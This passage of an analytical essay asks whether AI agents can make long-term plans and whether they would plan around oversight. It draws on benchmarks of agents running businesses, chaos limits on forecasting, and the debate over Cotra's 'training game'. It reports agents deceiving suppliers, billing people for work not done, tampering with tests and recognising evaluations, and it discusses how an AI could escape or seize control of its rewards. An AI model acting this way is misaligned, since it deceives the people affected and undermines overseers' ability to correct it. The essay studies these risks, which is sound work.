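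The models seem to manage this largely by avoiding search. In the block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. They did worse in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a warehouse, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so the player has to think ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The conventional programs also needed far less computing power, and they remain much better at finding the *shortest* plan.

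### Looking ahead inside a network

A language model can plan in writing, but a network might also look ahead internally before it produces any output. The clearest evidence that networks can do this comes from chess.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeats their analyses on other puzzles, summarises the method. Jenner's team chose puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the winning first move no longer worked. Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers ran the network on both positions. Then, one square at a time, they copied the numbers from the altered run into the original run and measured how far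 the network's preference for the winning move fell.

The network was representing a future move and using it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues found that the squares where later moves of the winning line would end had an unusually large effect on its choice. Those squares should matter little if the network only recognised moves that look good. They also found parts of the network that pass information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and disabling these parts hurt its choice of move. A simple program trained on the network's internal numbers could identify the player's following move, after the opponent's reply, with 92 per cent accuracy.

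*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined puzzles in which the network favours the winning move partway through its calculation but then drops it. The network's learned preferences about what a good move looks like can override its look-ahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to longer lines of play and to alternative moves. But networks seem to have trouble sustaining long internal plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban by building a path for each box internally. On a 40-by-40 level, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed.

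There is less evidence about how well language models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have usually decided beforehand how many words ahead to look, in one case four, so their results can't show how far ahead a model could plan. An agent that works for days probably relies much more on what it writes down than on how far it can look ahead internally.

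### Correcting a plan along the way

Agents built on language models usually write a rough plan, take an action, read the result and revise the plan. For long jobs they also keep notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Feedback can make an agent much more likely to complete a long plan. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which works 98 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected failure ruins the job. An agent that follows a fixed plan without checking succeeds about 13 per cent of the time (0.98^100). If it notices every failure and can retry the step once, it succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

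An agent can do well on OSWorld with little foresight by correcting its mistakes as it goes. Programming also lends itself to correction, because a failed test shows within seconds that something is wrong. Today's agents can follow a fixed plan in a puzzle whose rules they know completely, but in open-ended work they rely on correction, which they do well when feedback is quick and clear.

### A simulated year in business

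Running a business gives slower and less clear feedback. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built a business simulation called Vending-Bench. In the first version, a few models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's memory filled up.

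In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the model can see 69,000 tokens at once. By the end of the year, it can therefore see only about a thousandth of what it has written and has to rely on its notes and reminders for the rest.

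In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than measuring a person's score, so it may be too high or too low. The best models now work steadily through the whole year, which suggests that their remaining weakness is more in strategy than in the ability to keep working.

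*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test in which an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent has to work out from sales records and social media how satisfied customers are and what they would pay. Research takes days or weeks to produce benefits, and the harm from a bad decision may show up only later, when customers leave. Meanwhile, customers' tastes change and competitors improve.

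Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended the simulation with more than $1 million, and they did not do so consistently. The best agents planned ahead, writing programs to forecast lost customers and future cash. Yet every model earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules. The designers presumably knew the simulation well when they wrote those rules, but this is still a poor result for planners that could revise their strategy every week. In one failure, Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became more passive and stopped adapting once it had built up some cash, and then lost all its customers partway through.

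### Real shops and real customers

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called *Project Vend*. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the project's second phase, describes a clear improvement. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The model had better tools, such as a customer database and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. But one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its prices went up and its promises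 became more realistic.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent based on the same model, but this helped little. The manager reduced discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic says the manager failed partly because it shared the shopkeeper's blind spots. Having one agent check another's plan is less useful if both tend to make the same mistakes.

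People remained the biggest problem. One employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in one part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. The shopkeeper believed this and, after some more confusion, announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Another employee nearly got the agents to sign an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law. Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try, and they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

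Newer models have not done much better at starting businesses from nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money and that they made 12 sales in total. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. It sold nothing, and it turned away paying customers because it interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Fable made 11 of the sales but spent more on advertising than it earned.

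A new business run by people would also rarely make a profit in three days, so the losses prove little, and the agents' behaviour is more informative. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything. Almost all of them put themselves to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Another sent so many unwanted emails that its email providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. It hadn't planned for how people would react to the first thousand emails or to the invoices.

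### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows what AI agents can do when mistakes have minor consequences. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speeds in these equations can become infinite. In September 2026, a system of AI agents proved that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the work proceeded.

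OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups.

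The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century. The work on the problem took 2.7 million messages. Another model then needed 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

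This is strong evidence that AI systems can coordinate long and difficult work. It is weaker evidence that they can plan such a project alone, because people chose the problem, divided up the approaches, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and had ideas passed between groups. OpenAI also can't rule out that data from two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, although it denies that anyone on the project saw their unpublished work.

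The search also had unusual advantages. Thousands of agents could follow bad ideas without hindering work on good ones. A wrong proof did not make the equations harder to solve, and only one attempt had to succeed.

### Plans that meet opposition

An opponent can take these advantages away. Suppose each attempt at something has a chance p of working, and each failure has a chance d of alerting someone who puts a stop to it. If the agent can otherwise keep trying for as long as it likes, its chance of eventual success is:

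p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If failures have no consequences, d is 0 and the agent will eventually succeed, however small p is. If p is 1 per cent and d is 10 per cent, its chance of ever succeeding is only 9 per cent. With the same d, an agent whose attempts each work half the time would have a 91 per cent chance. Large numbers of attempts can make up for poor foresight in mathematics, but much less so against people who are watching. The formula also overstates the agent's chances, because real opponents learn from failed attempts and make the next one harder.

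Agents show some skill at planning around others. In a version of Vending-Bench where several models compete at the same location, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then charged $2.14 itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026). The plan worked because GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted how the others would respond. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda. Opus had actually paid $1.35, and had asked for a discount to $1.00 but not received it. The new supplier matched the false price.

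But the rivals in these games were other language models, and the suppliers were simulated. Chen and colleagues point out that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real business would believe. Success against such a supplier may therefore be weak evidence that a system would succeed against a suspicious person.

The failures in the real shop are also imperfect evidence. Anthropic suspects that many of them happened because training the model to be helpful made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. A model with different aims might be harder to fool. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the competitive simulation, so newer models can refuse requests. Still, resisting exploitation is easier than getting a wary person to do what a plan requires.

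Success on checkable work therefore carries over only partly to plans that depend on how people respond. An agent that had to get past people could use the same technical skill, persistence and ability to coordinate with copies of itself. It could practise the technical parts of its plan, where a computer gives the same answer every time. But it would also have to predict how particular people would respond, and agents running real businesses often misjudged this.

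## How far ahead can any planner see?

Greater intelligence extends foresight a long way in some systems and hardly at all in others. In a chaotic system such as the weather, even vastly better measurements let a planner predict only a few weeks further than its rivals. A plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions will probably fail, however intelligent the planner. But a planner with short foresight can still succeed if it can correct its course or aim for results that unexpected events are unlikely to prevent. Step 4 of the argument therefore doesn't require a system that can predict years ahead.

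### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences later. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every d days. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. The number of days this takes is:

T = d × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

In a system where errors double every two days, a forecaster whose initial error is a hundredth of the largest tolerable error can forecast about 13 days ahead, because the error can double about 6.6 times before the forecast becomes useless. A rival whose measurements are a thousand times as accurate gets only about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by about 20 days, to about 33.

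The rival's advantage is therefore limited to a middle range, since both can forecast five days ahead and neither can forecast 40. Forecasting a full year ahead would require an initial error about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerable error. For comparison, the observable universe is about 10^37 times as wide as an atom.

The doubling time makes a large difference:

| Errors double every | Extra foresight from 10 times the accuracy | From 1,000 times | From 1,000,000 times |
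|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 days | 7 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

It is hard to say which row best describes a company or a government, and parts of each may belong in different rows. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works and is wrong only about its starting state. A forecaster with a faulty model adds new errors every day, so correcting the model may extend foresight by more than the table suggests. A more intelligent planner could gain most from such corrections.

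### Barak and Edelman on chaos

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that AI systems might become far better than people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they argued that this would give AI systems much less of an advantage in planning over years. Large companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict, and small events can have large effects. Far enough ahead, even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

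Weather forecasting follows this pattern, since heavy computation is most useful for forecasts of days to weeks. Barak and Edelman also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions where effort helps and to skip those that a simple rule can answer or that nobody can.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would improve something people can measure, such as how selling at a loss would increase market share. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy that resembles a chess program's queen sacrifice, which only a huge tree of moves and countermoves can justify. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much, so the AI-run firm would have little or no advantage.

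Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average and chief executives of large companies 0.85. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

This is weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for experience, charm and judgement, and few people are exceptional in every respect. The average score of chief executives would therefore be moderate even if more intelligence always helped. In the same data, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above the average, so the larger companies had higher-scoring leaders. Edelman later conceded that the evidence from chief executives might be the weakest point in the essay.

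Barak and Edelman have a better argument about training. If each step of a task has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that teach the system anything useful shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 per cent chance per step, 37 per cent of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 does for 1,000. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try a different move, but a company can't go back a year and try a different decision.

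Language models partly avoid this difficulty because they can learn from text how slow processes, such as recessions, usually unfold. Much long-term planning also consists of short bouts of reasoning about a distant question. METR's rising time horizons show that training has not yet met an insurmountable barrier, although a 27-hour task takes far less time than a corporate strategy.

Results from 2026 fit Barak and Edelman's view of where AI would gain most. Models match skilled people on many coding tasks, while in CEO-BENCH every model earned less than a program with a few fixed rules. But agents in that test also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. They performed well below any limit set by chaos, so we can't use their results to locate that limit.

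### Trends that continue for decades

One reader argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the state moves around within fixed bounds, and far enough ahead, a forecaster can know only how often each state occurs. The weather in a given place behaves roughly like this, but wealth and technology have grown for a very long time without settling into a stable pattern. They must have some physical limit, but humanity is nowhere near it, so a long-term planner still has plenty to gain.

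Compound growth shows how this could work. If one company grows by 5 per cent a year for 30 years and another by 7 per cent, the first grows to 4.3 times its original size and the second to 7.6 times. Neither company needs to know what will happen in any particular year. The reader added that processes run at many speeds, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do this week.

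Barak answered that the predictable part of the distant future is usually simple enough for a simple method to capture. Everyone can see that growth compounds, for instance. A complicated strategy is more sensitive to noise, so it tends to lose its advantage over time. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI system would win through an elaborate, decades-long plan. It is weaker against a system that follows the same simple strategy as everyone else but carries it out better, as the company that grows by 7 per cent does.

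Readers also pointed out that a planner in a contest only has to see further than its opponent. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose a better time to attack. An extra 20 days of foresight is trivial compared with a decade, but it could decide a contest that ends within a month.

### Steering instead of predicting

Pinball has become a test case for whether chaos limits what an intelligent agent can *do*. The LessWrong essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that it does, because small errors grow so quickly that nobody can predict the ball's path after about a dozen bounces. Good players mostly avoid the problem by catching the ball with a flipper, aiming it at a ramp that scores points, and letting the ramp return it to the flipper. According to one reply to the essay, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited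 mainly by fatigue.

The essay is therefore right that chaos limits prediction, but wrong to conclude that it limits a player's score in the same way. Another reply describes speed, force and accurate prediction as substitutes for one another. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems can hold it in place without predicting it far ahead.

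A controller of this kind needs sensors and some way to act before errors grow. An AI agent has both when it repairs a program on a computer it can use freely. It has much less control over what a group of people will think of it in six months, because it may see only a few of their messages and can't correct shifts in their opinions every second.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2017) studied a slower version of the same problem. In their model, a decision-maker tries to stay adapted to a changing environment and pays for each adjustment. They calculated the value of accurate forecasts at each distance into the future. According to LSE's *Valuing predictability*, they found that short-run accuracy often matters more than long-run accuracy, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

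This result weakens Barak and Edelman's conclusion more than their premise. If planners rarely need to see far ahead, a limit on long-range forecasting doesn't protect anyone from a planner that is excellent at short range and adjusts as it goes. But superhuman long-range foresight would also be less valuable to an AI system. The result applies only when a planner can adjust, and an agent whose overseers shut it down after its first suspicious action has no chance to correct its plan.

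Planners can also prepare for surprises by choosing aims that would be useful in many situations. Suppose ten situations are equally likely and a planner can't tell which will arise. A plan made for only one of them has a 10 per cent chance of being useful, whereas spare money or computing power would help in most of them. An agent that can't foresee the future therefore has a reason to gather general resources, which is one of the behaviours that worry Carlsmith. Overseers can prepare in the same way. For example, backing up important data can help them recover from many kinds of failure, including ones they didn't foresee.

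Some outcomes also last, which makes the distant future easier to predict once they have happened. A company that has closed for good will almost certainly still be closed in five years. A planner may be unable to foresee how such an outcome will come about and still correctly predict what follows from it.

### Are people already near the limit?

Chaos would matter more to the argument if people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are roughly at that point in some important fields. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) introduces an essay in which they compare AI to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it like a separate species.

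"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will "blow past human performance", as it did in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, it attributes most of the remaining error to randomness in the events themselves. This corresponds to the term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier score, where q is the event's true probability, and no forecaster can reduce it. The paper names forecasting and persuasion as two such fields. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten quotes the prediction in full.

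Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, looked for points of agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They expect current benchmarks to saturate by 2028, but think AI systems will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The second prediction is about reliability, and a system could forecast better than any human while still being unreliable at a task like booking a trip.

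Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than the best people at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about human limits in forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, at least, "falsified" is premature, because by the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had only roughly caught up with the best people on short-term questions.

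Parity doesn't confirm their view either, because a system that will become far more accurate than people would also pass through the human level. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the superforecasters' median is only a reference point and that AI systems may exceed it. The pace of progress from here will be more informative. Astral Codex Ten put the bots' progress at about 0.9 points a month on a scale where professional forecasters scored about 36. If people are near the limit, this progress should soon slow sharply. Astral Codex Ten said the answer should be clear within two years.

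The forecasting results also don't measure persuasion, which matters more for a plan that has to get past people. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, citing the difficulty of taking a bone from a dog. A reader replied that people are much better at this than other dogs are, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it prefers. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against what they see as their own interests. An AI system could instead mislead an overseer into approving a harmful action that the overseer sincerely believes serves everyone's interests.

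### How much room is left?

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how far AI could surpass people at forecasting. It starts from a sceptical argument by Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets. In that study, the markets' typical error was only 3 per cent smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports results and 6 per cent smaller for film revenues. Reeves argues that if all the extra information in the markets helped so little, most of the remaining uncertainty may be irreducible.

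Sport is unusually hard to predict, however. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch if they knew who would win. In the sports data, markets beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by 0.04 in Brier score. On Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, the professionals beat the same baseline by 0.13, so world events are evidently more predictable than football games between evenly matched teams.

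Astral Codex Ten then estimates the average probability that the best possible AI forecaster would give to an event that the market puts at 50 per cent and that will in fact happen. The estimate is 54 per cent if AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 56 per cent if AI surpasses Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety surpasses ordinary superforecasters. It rises to 62 per cent if the gap is comparable to that between chess programs and grandmasters. These are rough analogies, and Astral Codex Ten admits to "napkin math" that relied partly on AI, but it still gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass top humans.

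Even a modest forecasting advantage can be valuable, depending on how a planner uses it. Suppose an AI system could correctly predict 60 per cent of events that the best human forecasters consider a coin toss. If it made 100 separate bets at even odds, it would have a 97 per cent chance of winning more than half, compared with 46 per cent for someone who guessed. But a plan that needed ten such predictions to all be right would work only 0.6 per cent of the time. Better forecasting would therefore make an AI system rich much sooner than it would enable a complicated plot.

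### Expecting to lose without knowing how

The opposing argument is that people trying to anticipate a stronger opponent also face limits on prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has long used chess to make this point. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict which moves will lead to defeat, but can be almost certain of losing. The idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself.

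Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the reasoning with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers, who were weaker players, therefore could not always predict its moves, but they still knew that it would choose moves aimed at winning.

Suppose that before every move by Deep Blue, you assign a probability to each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realized if Deep Blue chose it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did. Knowing how a player chooses its moves can therefore help you predict the result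 more than your probabilities for the moves themselves.

Chess data show the same contrast between moves and results. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examined 6,082 positions in which at least ten moves were nearly as good as the best one. A basic model that always bet on the most likely move was right less than 18 per cent of the time. Results are much easier to predict from the players' Elo ratings, which summarise their past games. For a player rated D points above an opponent, the expected share of the points is:

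1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives the 64 per cent share reported in *Depth of Satisficing* (2015). The 98.8 per cent win rate mentioned earlier, for a chess system against the strongest human player, would correspond to a lead of about 770 points.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger because nobody can describe exactly how an AI system would escape, but it doesn't establish that the system would succeed. We can predict that Deep Blue will win because we know it is stronger at chess than its opponent and is trying to win. A system's skill at coding is much weaker evidence of its strength in a contest with its overseers, and whether its aims would conflict with theirs is a separate question.

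### How far the world resembles chess

A weaker chess player can beat a stronger one who starts with fewer pieces. Astral Codex Ten reports that when computers first overtook the human champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to restore the human advantage, and that the handicap needed has since risen to about 2.4 pawns. Overseers normally start with a large advantage of this kind because they control the machines an AI system runs on. One participant in the pinball discussion similarly argued that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people are giving AI systems as many advantages as they can.

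In chess, both players can see the whole board. In the real world, an AI system may not know which of its actions people record, and skill can't always make up for the missing information. Its overseers also miss information if the system acts faster than they can read. Chess programs can also practise against themselves millions of times, whereas an AI system may get only one attempt against a particular group of people.

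The lack of fixed rules helps both sides. A chess player can't switch off the opponent halfway through a game, but overseers can switch off an AI. But someone who wants a high score at pinball could use a magnet or open the back of the machine, and a calculation about bouncing balls would not rule that out. According to Arbital, superhuman play is impossible only in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best strategy, such as noughts and crosses. A more open situation gives a stronger planner more room to do something its opponents never considered.

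Finally, overseers can use AI themselves, whereas a grandmaster in a tournament has to play alone. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between a long-term AI planner and people assisted by other AI systems. Those assistants could match much of the planner's speed and technical skill, provided they work for the people who rely on them.

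## Would a model that foresees oversight plan around it?

AI agents have already planned around oversight without being told to. In the cases outsiders have examined, they mostly did it to get a good score on a task, and showed little sign of aims that reach far beyond the task. Step 5 of the argument therefore holds, but in a less dramatic form than its proponents feared. Training may push an agent hard towards a good result while its overseers also care how it gets there, so its aims can conflict with theirs even if it has no hidden ambition.

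### Looking good and being good

The most detailed case for step 5 starts from the mistakes people make when they give rewards. In the 2022 essay about the model Alex, Cotra points out that human judges tend to prefer answers that fit their opinions. They also notice quick gains more than slow or widespread harms, and they underrate rare disasters. Alex would know about these biases from the judges' ratings. Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

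So a misleading answer sometimes gets more reward than an honest one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have gotten more reward by keeping quiet. Training reinforces whatever behavior gets more reward. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". The model behaves well where its judges can see, and disregards what they intended whenever following their intent would reduce its reward.

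The obvious remedy is to punish deception. Suppose that a lie nobody notices earns one extra point of reward, that a lie somebody catches costs L points, and that judges catch a share c of lies. The average gain from lying is:

(1 − c) − cL

Lying gains points on average whenever c, the share of lies that judges catch, is below 1 / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a caught lie. With a penalty of 9 points, this means judges must catch fewer than 10 per cent of lies.

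Now suppose a model has 100 chances to lie. In 80 of them judges would catch half of all lies, and in the other 20 they would catch only 2 per cent. A model that can't tell these situations apart would lose 304 points on average by always lying, so training teaches it to be honest. But a model that can tell them apart would gain 16 points on average by lying only in the 20 safer situations. To remove that gain, the judges would have to raise the penalty to 49 points or catch more of those lies. The numbers are invented, but they show why foresight matters to step 5, because rewards that teach one model to be honest can teach a more perceptive model to lie when it is unlikely to be caught.

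Cotra expected the simple safety measures of the time to stop most everyday misbehaviour. These included more thoughtful judges, clearer instructions, more varied training, and artificial temptations with a penalty for giving in. But she argued that each measure only changes which behaviour scores best. Artificial temptations, for example, reward a model for working out whether a temptation is real. Even if judges never made an exploitable mistake, an honest model would score no better than one that simply aimed for the highest score.

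Cotra conceded that this does limited harm while people are in control. Students, employees and advertisers all behave similarly. She worried about what the strategy would become once huge numbers of copies of the model were working in the outside world, faster than people can follow. The model might then get the most reward by seizing control of the rewards. If people stopped a first attempt and penalised it, the model might learn to wait for a better opportunity.

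That last part is much more speculative than the rest, because it depends on how a habit learned under supervision carries over to a situation that training didn't cover. Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might be the simpler strategy for a network to learn, so training might settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She did not find their arguments compelling, but only experiments can answer the question.

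Models have since begun to do part of what Cotra described. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models reasoned about the reward process during reinforcement learning, and about "what the grader wants" during tests. Hobbhahn, who studies deception in AI models, thinks models now game their training in practice.

This supports Cotra's premise that a capable model will take its judges into account. It doesn't show that the models deceived anyone, since a student who thinks about what an examiner wants may simply write a better answer.

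### Short tasks and long plots

Barak and Edelman doubt that this sort of training would lead to long-term plotting. They define a system's goal as whatever best explains its actions in hindsight, and call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world. They expect companies to keep training models on short tasks that someone can grade. They think a long-term goal would reliably emerge from such training only if pursuing it also helped with the short tasks.

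Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept one low score, and get easy high scores afterwards. They think this worry is unfounded, because training rewarded the system for each task separately and never for its total across tasks.

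Language models already have a similar opportunity and don't use it. After ten repetitions of the word "blah", the next word is easy to predict. A model that optimized its average success over a long text could therefore write "blah" forever, even though its first few predictions would be bad. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training scored its predictions one word at a time on text people had written.

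Barak and Edelman add that people would lose control only if systems with long-term goals were so much more useful than short-term ones that nobody could compete without them. Otherwise people could rely on short-term systems, including for defence. In a footnote, they allow that short training might produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to a system built to care about the distant future.

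In the comments on the essay, one reader described two ways in which the accident could happen.

The first involves tampering. A company can judge an AI programmer by reading its code or by running the code and measuring the results. Measuring usually works better, so companies will be tempted to rely on it. But code that hides its faults from the measurements also scores well. Suppose the company discovers some of this tampering weeks later and penalises the model for it. The model may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover within a few weeks. In the second case, the company has trained it to care about what happens weeks from now. Every later investigation that reaches further back would lengthen that period. The reader's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that this would become a significant problem.

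Edelman replied that companies would notice, because a model that tampers with measurements hurts its employer, as a dishonest employee does, and hiding every trace would be very hard. Another reader thought companies would penalise the cases they found until no more turned up, and would then consider the problem solved. Edelman's reply is more convincing for faults that cost the company money than for harm that falls on other people.

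In the second mechanism, a model picks up some long-term goal by chance. Good scores would protect that goal, because training changes models that score badly. Nearly any long-term goal would therefore lead the model to score well, whereas the only short-term goal that would do so is scoring well for its own sake. Training depends only on scores, so it can't distinguish between these goals. The reader gave this a 25 per cent chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

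Edelman called the idea speculative but plausible. He pointed out that it would have to happen almost every time to refute the essay, since otherwise people could use the systems in which it hadn't happened. The reader answered that people might be unable to tell which systems those were. That answer seems right, and it makes measuring hidden aims more important than either side's percentages.

Since then, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have proposed a method called MONA, which builds short-sightedness into training. An overseer rewards each step according to how wise it looks for the long run, and the model gets no credit for what the step later makes possible. The model therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick whose benefit comes several steps later. In three small test settings, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the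 overseer couldn't detect the cheating. A likely drawback is that the model can't learn from good results that its overseer failed to foresee.

### How often do models recognise a test?

A model can plan around oversight only if it has some idea of when and how people are watching. Most research on this examines whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which is one part of situational awareness. The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions testing in the reasoning it writes before it answers.

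Such remarks have become more common. Hobbhahn reported rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models after further reinforcement learning. Some models looked for the program that would grade their work. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports 10 to 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing about it. Researchers can look for signs of this in the network's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Live in the Future describes a later Anthropic method that turns internal activity into readable text, with the advantage that it includes a comparison with real conversations.

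| Model and setting | Evidence | Share of cases |
|---|---|---:|
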